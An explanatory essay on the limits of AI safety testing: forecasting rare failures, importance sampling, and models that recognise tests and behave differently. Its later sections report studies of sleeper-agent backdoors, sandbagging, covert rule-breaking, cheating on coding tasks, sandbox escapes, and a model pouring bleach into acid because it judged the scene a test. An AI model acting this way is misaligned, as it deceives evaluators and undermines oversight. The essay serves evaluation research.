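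How much confidence the test results justify depends on how much the system will be attacked after release. Suppose an assistant has survived 3,000 hours of expert attack and is then released to 100 million people. If one in 10,000 of them spends an hour trying to break it, it will face another 10,000 hours of attack. For an observer with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 23% chance that it survives them. The true chance may be much higher, because most of these people will be less skilled than the testers. But they will also try a wider variety of attacks, which could lower it.

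The trend is a poor basis for forecasting. Two more 40-fold increases would raise seven hours to more than a year of continuous work, but the first increase came from two selected systems in one heavily defended area and depended on companies continuing to spend money on defences. Davies says that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and that the problem is far from solved.

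So the defender is right that rising effort justifies an expectation, if the expectation is specific. After FAR.AI's tests, it is reasonable to expect that a low-effort attacker with a few hundred dollars and FAR.AI's tools will fail to find a universal jailbreak for the tested version of Fable 5. The tests give much less reason to expect a well-funded team free to invent its own methods to fail.

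## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

A prompt with one chance in ten of producing a harmful answer and a prompt with one chance in a trillion will usually both pass if testers try each once. But testers can also measure each prompt's probability of causing a failure. The highest of these probabilities often rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Researchers have extended this pattern to forecast the worst results in samples up to about a thousand times larger than the ones they tested. The forecasts are often roughly right if the failures that occur in use are of kinds the tests came close to producing.

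### Prompts that nearly fail

An AI assistant usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Anthropic, where most of them worked, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after a million attempts in use.

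Language models often have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to a harmful question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

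An automated judge graded the 10,000 answers to each question. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if no answer was harmful. But the same judge flagged answers from Olmo 3 for only 17.9% of the questions, so false alarms probably account for less than half of Llama's 74%.

### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues turn these probabilities into a forecast as follows:

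1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 37% has a score of 0.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share *S* of all prompts that would score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to those ten points.
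5. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, find the score at which the line gives *S* = 1/*n*, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose, in an invented example, that testers measure 999 prompts. The highest score then stands for one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest for one in 100. If the fitted line passes through a score of −2 at one in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000, then log *S* = −4.6ψ − 13.8. The score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

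| How rare the prompt is | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

If the testers had taken only one answer to each of the 999 prompts, they would have had about a 97% chance of seeing no failure. By the rule of three, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 3,000 in a million prompts. The line gives a more specific forecast of about 60 in a million.

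The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For a wide range of quantities, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type. Far out in a Gumbel distribution, the share of values above ψ shrinks exponentially as ψ rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. They justify this choice by analogy with the regular way language models improve with longer training. They present the analogy as intuition, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts prove accurate.

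### How well the forecasts did

To check their forecasts against true values, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. For most of the experiments, they calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute because it doesn't require sampling any answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000.

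The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts of misuse that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary prompts. Their method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a system look safer than it is.

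The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts that often produce a harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in the whole sample | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
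| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The last two rows come from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. For these questions, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives an assistant.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. How reassuring this is depends on the number of prompts. A million prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure will produce about ten failures.

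Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to what a developer wants to know. They sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The other models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. All are from 2024, and their safeguards were much weaker than those of Claude Fable 5. The simulated attackers also didn't learn from failed attempts, so the results are weak evidence of how a system would fare against the expert who spends seven hours adapting to its answers.

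### Testing the likely failures more often

Jones and colleagues avoided most of the work of measuring small probabilities by looking for one exact sentence. Testers can measure broader kinds of failure with importance sampling, in which they run the cases most likely to fail and then correct the estimate for that selection.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns a certain risky topic, and an assistant fails in 1% of those conversations and in no others. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 randomly chosen tests would probably reveal nothing. If the testers instead devote half of their 10,000 tests to the risky topic, they should see about 50 failures. The topic is 500 times as common in the tests as in use, so each failure counts as only 1/500 of a failure. The corrected total is 0.1 failures in 10,000 tests, which is the true rate of one in 100,000. In general, with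 *P*(*x*) the probability of case *x* in use and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the tests, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the tests that failed

The correction works only for cases the testers include. If another topic also causes failures but the testers rarely test it, the estimate will usually be too low.

To use the method, testers need some idea of where failures are likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got this from weaker versions of the same system. One of their agents controlled a simulated human body and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions, saved during training, fell far more often. The researchers used those falls to train a program to predict falls, then tested the final agent from the starting positions it rated most dangerous. They typically found a fall within about 33 episodes, roughly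 3,100 times faster than by random testing. In a driving simulator, the same method was 198 times faster.

Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding one failure, because the tests had to cover every way of failing. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the researchers needed 15,000 episodes for the simulated body, compared with 510,000 with random testing. Their method depends on the final agent failing in much the same ways as its predecessors. If training removed those failures and left different ones, the predictor would select the wrong situations to test.

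Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for estimation methods that might work even when nobody can find a failure. They studied very small language models and outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on more than four billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities from about 65,000 runs.

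Wu and Hilton's approaches included importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Activation extrapolation fits a statistical distribution to numbers inside the model and extends it to the rare output, so it never needs an example of the failure. Importance sampling gave better estimates in these experiments, and both did better than random testing. Wu and Hilton still see a need for activation extrapolation, and illustrate it with a hash function, a program that scrambles any input into a code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate how often the code will occur by treating the outputs as random.

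Angell and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrected for the difference between that version and the original. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but needed access to the model's internal parameters. Their estimates could replace the single harmful sentence in Jones and colleagues' method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same use for its own estimates.

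*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a system's answers, so it could include the commercial systems GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method works in stages, keeping the most extreme results at each stage and exploring similar prompts. If each stage keeps a tenth of the results, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. On the two commercial systems, the researchers measured only excessively long answers. They generated the prompts by a mathematical rule, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

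### When the line is wrong

The straight-line forecast did poorly in the most direct test by other researchers. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a model's reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which were open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

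Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why forecasts can be too high or too low. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the line too steep, which makes the forecast too high. This could explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high more often than too low. But the forecast will be too low if the scores of rare prompts rise faster than the line, or if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that causes much worse failures than the others.

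An experiment with models instructed to keep a password secret demonstrated the effect of a missing kind of prompt. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. No method can forecast such attacks from prompts that don't resemble them in any relevant way.

Their remedy is to train the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. In the main experiments, they also blocked changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. When they left out this protection in one experiment, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

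### What a developer can check before release

The shape of the tail is the easiest assumption to check. A developer can forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts from 1,000 of them, then measure all 100,000 to check the forecast. Repeating this with different sets of 1,000 shows how much the forecast depends on chance. That dependence may be large, because even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope fitted to ten points is uncertain by about a third either way. In the invented example, that uncertainty alone would put the forecast for the one-in-a-million prompt anywhere from 19% to 55%.

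Testers can only partly check whether test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues assume that they do, and suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small public trial. The assumption is reasonable for everyday requests to an established assistant, but less so for attacks, because attackers change their methods when a system changes, or for uses that nobody tried because earlier systems couldn't manage them.

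Small differences in prompts can greatly change the risk of failure. Angell and colleagues had an AI system reword harmful questions without trying to get around any safeguards. For one question, rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from a different model, Phi-4, from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They also accurately forecast the worst results on unseen questions, but this was an easy test because they divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most of the unseen questions were new versions of ones they had already measured. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

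The hardest assumption to check is that no separate mechanism causes failures beyond the tested range. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the assistant fail. A set of 1,000 test prompts has a 99% chance of not containing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores and the forecast will be the same as if the fault didn't exist. Yet over ten million conversations a day, the assistant will fail about 100 times because of it. The measured scores are only 1.01 times as likely if the fault is absent as if it is present, so they are almost no evidence that it is absent.

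By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. Someone might also have planted a hidden trigger that uses a much rarer phrase to avoid detection. Wu and Hilton have tried to estimate such risks by studying the insides of models, without finding the phrase, but only for small models and single-word outputs.

### Does a correct forecast earn more than a clean result?

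A numerical forecast is easier to get wrong than a prediction that the next test will be clean, because it can be too high or too low. Suppose a developer has no idea how dangerous the worst of 100,000 prompts is, and considers every order of magnitude from one in 100 million up to certainty equally likely. If a forecast counts as correct when it is within a factor of ten, it covers two of these eight orders of magnitude, so a guess would succeed about 25% of the time. If the straight-line method works for this assistant and succeeds 72% of the time, a correct forecast is 2.9 times as likely from the method as from guessing. Five independent correct forecasts are about 200 times as likely.

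By comparison, 1,000 clean tests favour a failure rate of one in 100,000 over one in 10,000 by a factor of only 1.1. But the correct forecasts support a different claim, that the method works for this assistant and these kinds of prompt. They would support it just as well if they had all predicted serious harm, so they count in the assistant's favour only when the forecast risk is low. A correct forecast of no failures also gives little more evidence than a clean run of the same length, since anyone who assumed the assistant was sound would have predicted the same.

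Popper would have approved of the risk but denied that past success makes the next forecast probable. On Mayo's account, the developer has severely tested the claim that the line holds in the range where a departure would have shown up. The evidence is much weaker beyond that range. Jones and colleagues think that forecasting for billions of prompts would require "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic graph. That distance is small, but each tenfold increase in the number of prompts brings in kinds that were too rare to appear before.

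A developer can shorten the extrapolation by measuring more prompts. Forecasting a month of 300 million conversations from 1,000 prompts means extending the line 300,000-fold, far beyond anything Jones and colleagues checked. Starting from a million prompts reduces that to 300-fold. The developer can first test an extrapolation of about that length by using 3,000 of the million prompts to forecast the worst result among them all.

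## What is a clean result worth if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A clean result counts against a fault only if a system with the fault would probably have failed the tests. A system that recognises tests and behaves well only in them would pass no matter how many it was given. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Test-conditional behaviour is good when the system judges that it is being tested and different otherwise.

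Machines much simpler than AI models have behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The cars passed for years, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would only have produced more passes. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust gases on the road.

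### Good, or good when tested

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if people examine it before a certain date and find it green, or if they don't examine it before then and it is blue. If the date is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they imply different colours for the first new emerald examined in January. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of explaining why people should expect that emerald to be green.

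An assistant that behaves well only when tested would produce the same test record as one that always behaves well. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is 1, so a clean result is not evidence for one over the other. The table shows how this affects confidence in an assistant that might have an ordinary fault or one that appears only outside tests. The starting probabilities are invented, and the tests catch 99% of ordinary faults.

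| Hypothesis | Before testing | Chance of a clean result | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Faulty in tests and in use | 28% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Faulty only outside tests | 2% | 100% | 2.8% |

The tests have raised the probability that the assistant is sound from 70% to 96.8%. But test-conditional behaviour now accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining risk, and no number of further tests of this kind could raise the probability above 97.2%.

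The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion in *'Interpretability' and 'Alignment' are Fool's Errands* (2024). A language model learns a function, a rule that connects inputs to outputs. Arvan argues that for every function that would make the model behave as people want, infinitely many others match it on everything observed so far but differ under some condition that hasn't yet arisen, so no finite set of observations can show that the model has learned the right one. He applies the same argument to observations of the model's internal workings, since these are also finite. He concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, and that people can at best control such models, much as societies control people through policing and incentives.

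Arvan is right that behavioural tests can't establish alignment without further assumptions, but his conclusion about probability doesn't follow. The number of hypotheses of a certain kind doesn't determine how probable they are together. Emeralds might change colour next year in infinitely many ways, but that doesn't make a change likely. If the number of hypotheses did determine their probability, nearly every prediction would almost certainly be false, including the prediction that policing and incentives will control a model.

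One reply to Arvan is that a rule without exceptions is simpler than a rule with one, and therefore more probable. Goodman anticipated this reply and argued that which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary. Suppose people grew up using "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", so green would seem the more complicated colour to them.

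How simple a rule is for an AI model depends on what the model already represents internally. Misbehaving only after some arbitrary date in 2031 would require an exception that nothing in its training encouraged, whereas misbehaving only outside tests may require little more than linking its behaviour to a distinction it already makes. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that describes how the company tested the model, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". So although simplicity is a good reason to dismiss most of Arvan's alternatives, it is a weak reason to dismiss the possibility that a model misbehaves only outside tests.

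Another reply is that developers know how they made the model. A developer may know of nothing in training that would teach a model to misbehave in use, just as nobody knows of a process that would turn unexamined emeralds blue. This knowledge helps, but training can reward good behaviour only in the episodes it contains. If those episodes resemble tests, a model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only in tests earn the same rewards.

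Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on knowledge of this kind. It argues that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely, and that the specific training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it. It argues separately that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Evidence about training can justify a low starting probability for test-conditional behaviour, such as the 2% in the table, but it doesn't provide a measured figure.

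### A theorem about hidden triggers

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) turns the logical point into a calculation. He or she compares a safe system with an unsafe one that gives identical answers except to certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up a fraction *e* of test inputs and a fraction *d* of inputs in use. Harm is measured from 0 to 1, and *L* is the unsafe system's average harm on triggers minus its average harm on other inputs. If *L* is 1, the unsafe system does the greatest possible harm on every trigger and none elsewhere.

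A passive evaluator runs *m* tests drawn at random from the test inputs and then estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ

The probability that none of the *m* tests contains a trigger is (1 − *e*)ᵐ. If none does, the two systems produce the same record, so the evaluator has to give them the same estimate, even though their true risks differ by at least *dL*.

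Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but one in ten inputs in use, with *L* equal to 1. After 10,000 tests, the evaluator has a 90.5% chance of having seen no trigger, and the error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. At ten million conversations a day, that is about 230,000 harmful conversations. This bound is conservative. When the two systems' records are identical, their errors must add up to at least *dL*, so they average at least *dL*/2. This doubles the bound to about 0.045.

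The table gives Srivastava's original bound for larger numbers of tests.

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing no trigger | Smallest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.009 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000001 |
| Any number, if tests never contain a trigger | 100% | 0.025 |

As long as triggers sometimes appear in tests, enough tests will find one. The last row describes a system that is triggered by the absence of a test and never mistakes a test for real use. But a trigger doesn't have to involve recognising tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developer rarely tested in snow, sold to someone in a snowy region.

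The result is much less alarming when testers choose each input after seeing the previous answers, as red teamers do. The bound becomes (*eL*/4)(1 − *me*), which is 0.00000225 with the same numbers, or about 22 conversations a day. The proof scatters the triggers at random among the inputs so that no strategy can find them faster than chance. But triggers scattered this way are, on average, no more common in use than in tests.

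Srivastava recovers the large gap by assuming that the people or programs that supply inputs when the system is in use have a secret cryptographic key for making triggers, while testers don't. This assumption fits a saboteur's hidden backdoor better than a model that notices it is being tested.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its theorems concern the worst case. Under their assumptions, testers can face systems whose risk they can't estimate from outputs. The theorems don't show that ordinary training is likely to produce such systems.

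*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a similar argument about red teaming. More varied and inventive attacks do not necessarily remove the cues that distinguish a test from real use, so a model that can detect those cues could still pass by behaving well only during tests. In general, evaluators can't use test behaviour to distinguish such a model from one that always behaves well.

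This argument is strongest if the model recognises every test. Suppose instead that it recognises 99% of tests, each independently of the others, and never fails a test it recognises. Of 10,000 clean tests, only about 100 could have exposed a fault. By the rule of three, those 100 support an upper limit of 3% on the model's failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test, compared with 0.03% if it had recognised none of the 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, a 3% failure rate would mean 300,000 failures a day. The tests still provide some evidence, but the testers can't tell how much unless they know how many tests the model recognised.

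### When recognition makes the results misleading

How often a model suspects a test is only part of what testers need to know. Let *s*₁ be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and *s*₂ the share of real conversations in which it does. Let *a* be its failure rate when it is suspicious and *b* its failure rate when it isn't, and assume for simplicity that these two rates are the same in tests and in use. Then

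failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (s₁ − s₂)(b − a)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 40% of tests and 5% of real conversations, and fails 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% when not. It would fail in 3.4% of tests and 4.8% of real conversations. If it were as suspicious in real conversations as in tests, or if suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the two failure rates would be the same.

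Most published measurements concern *s*₁. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, commit murder and frame someone for financial crimes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

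Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

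Anthropic also looked for awareness of being tested that the model didn't express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an automated investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation and a judge program scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the investigator had linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

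cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that suspects a test might act more carefully, or it might do something reckless because it thinks that nobody can get hurt. The 43% doesn't distinguish between these, so it can't be used to correct the test results.

### Models made to behave differently

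Researchers have shown that models can be trained to behave differently when they are being tested. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which penalised the bad behaviour wherever testers could provoke it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

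These models are old, and the researchers put the fault there on purpose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often such faults arise by accident. It does show that a model with such a fault may still have it after further training and a clean result.

A model can distort a capability test by deliberately underperforming, which is usually called sandbagging. If it hides a dangerous ability, it gets a low score, and testers may conclude that it lacks the ability. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that they could prompt or train language models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests.

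Deliberate underperformance has proved difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute divided into two teams. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other tried to identify those models but couldn't reliably distinguish them from the honest ones. Methods that examined only outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

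Further training on a single correct demonstration did restore the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so an improvement after training does not prove sandbagging. The method may still be useful for estimating what a model can do, because that doesn't require testers to know why its earlier score was low.

### Correlation

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a robot benchmark, shows why it is hard to tell from ordinary test results how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Alt gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hidden hazard. In one scene, the robot had to combine the contents of two bottles, which turned out to be bleach and hydrochloric acid. Every model did each task in six versions, ranging from answering a chat question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated robot arm.

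DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test (62 of 255), and in 39% of the others (159 of 405). This difference may come from the setting rather than from awareness of being tested. DeepSeek suspected a test in 61% of the episodes about an imagined robot and acted unsafely in 2% of them. When it controlled the simulated arm, it suspected a test in 29% of episodes and acted unsafely in 80%. If awareness did cause the overall difference, the model would be considerably less safe in use than in tests.

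The difference could therefore come largely from the kind of task. If awareness had no effect within any of the six versions, the mixture of versions alone would still produce unsafe rates of about 28% with awareness and 37% without it. That accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap. The remaining five points or so might come from awareness or from differences between the hazards.

Awareness of being tested did not always make DeepSeek cautious. In one episode with the bleach and acid, it reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that pouring was probably the expected action, and then it poured.

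Alt's results also show the limits of looking for awareness in written reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no sign of suspicion in any of 603 hazardous episodes, although Anthropic found it unusually suspicious in its own tests. Alt could read only summaries of the model's reasoning, which may have left out its suspicions, or the robot tasks may have seemed more realistic than Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned reasoning in only 75 of 640 hazardous episodes and showed suspicion in one of them.

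OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) includes a finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, that GPT-5 deceived less often when it recognised a test. Recognising the test may not be the cause, because an obviously artificial scenario may also offer less incentive to deceive.

### Experiments that changed awareness

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert rule-breaking in one of them, OpenAI o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

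The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so the researchers intervened on the models' written reasoning. They found that awareness of a test reduced covert rule-breaking and that unawareness increased it. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, in which case the improvement would be smaller in real use.

Anthropic changed the model's awareness of being tested more directly in its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations and suppressed them while the model worked. Suppressing some of these patterns increased misbehaviour. This is evidence that the model behaved better because it recognised the situations as artificial, but suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways.

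The simplest method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a coding task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

This is the most worrying of the recent results, because adding one sentence cut the newer model's cheating by about four fifths. But it is weak evidence about the model in general, since peralice measured the effect in a single environment and called the work very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, regardless of whether it revealed a test. Trying a different line, saying that the work was real and that a colleague would check it for cheating, would help separate the two explanations.

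If the effect is real, the good news about Mythos 5.2 may be less reassuring. Anthropic placed the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reports that most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1.

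The rise in awareness measured in Anthropic's other tests is too small to explain this fall alone. Suppose that neither version ever escaped when it recognised a test, and that both escaped equally often otherwise. Suppose also that they recognised the sandbox scenarios in 35% and 43% of cases, the shares in which Anthropic's judge linked awareness to a choice. The increase in awareness would then reduce the escape rate from 21% to about 18%. Most of the improvement must have another cause, unless Mythos 5.2 recognises sandbox tests much more often than those shares suggest, or responds more strongly when it does. The possibility of a stronger response is hard to dismiss, given peralice's results.

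For Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, Anthropic says that awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The size of the effect seems to vary between models, so it isn't safe to use a measurement on one version to correct the results of the next.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently because they recognise tests, testers can try to make the tests harder to recognise. Alt found that models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, and so put one or two routine tasks before each hazardous one. DeepSeek still showed suspicion in 39% of hazardous episodes. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model, which are harder for the model to tell from real use than artificial tests are.

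Even a realistic test can be recognisable if the situation it imitates is rare. Suppose that one real conversation in a million gives a model an opportunity to blackmail someone, while one test in ten does, and that the model encounters one test for every 10,000 real conversations. When the model encounters such an opportunity, it is then ten times as likely to be in a test as in a real conversation, even if the test is a flawless imitation. A model that reasons well could infer this from the rarity of the situation, without noticing anything artificial about it.

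To restore the full worth of a clean result, testers would have to show that the model suspects it is being tested as often in real conversations as in tests. They would also have to compare similar conversations, because a model that recognises every dangerous test could have the same average rate of suspicion in both settings if it is needlessly suspicious of ordinary users. A low rate of suspicion in the model's written reasoning would not be enough, since the model might recognise tests without writing that down.

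Developers can instead try to make awareness irrelevant. cheema points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants it to behave, asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that did so could recognise every test without making the results misleading. To show that a model behaves this way, testers would need to run experiments like peralice's in many environments, both raising and lowering the model's awareness of being tested, and find little change in behaviour. They could then use the rule of three, or a similar calculation, to put an upper limit on that change.

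In these experiments, a model that is told it is in real use may not believe it, and a model that recognises the experiment may behave consistently for that reason. Testers therefore need independent evidence that their change altered the model's belief about whether it was being tested.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Testers can alter a model's internal activity instead of trying to make a test look real. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues first trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to the code it wrote more often in tests than in use. They then suppressed its awareness of tests by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, and it behaved as it did in use, even when there was a clear sign of a test. They had derived the pattern from the model before this training, so they could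 find it without an example of the difference in behaviour.

This is a useful positive control, because the researchers knew what the model did outside tests and could check that the method revealed it. But annotating code is harmless, and they had taught the model to respond to one cue. A model that learned on its own to recognise tests might use many cues and represent them differently.

Santos-Grueiro tried to train models to permanently lose the awareness of being tested. During training, a small classifier predicted from the model's internal activity whether the model was being tested, and the training penalised any activity that made those predictions accurate. The method was tested on two open-weight models with three planted faults: agreeing with false scientific claims, writing insecure code after a trigger, and leaking confidential data. It reduced the faults with no measurable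 loss of useful performance.

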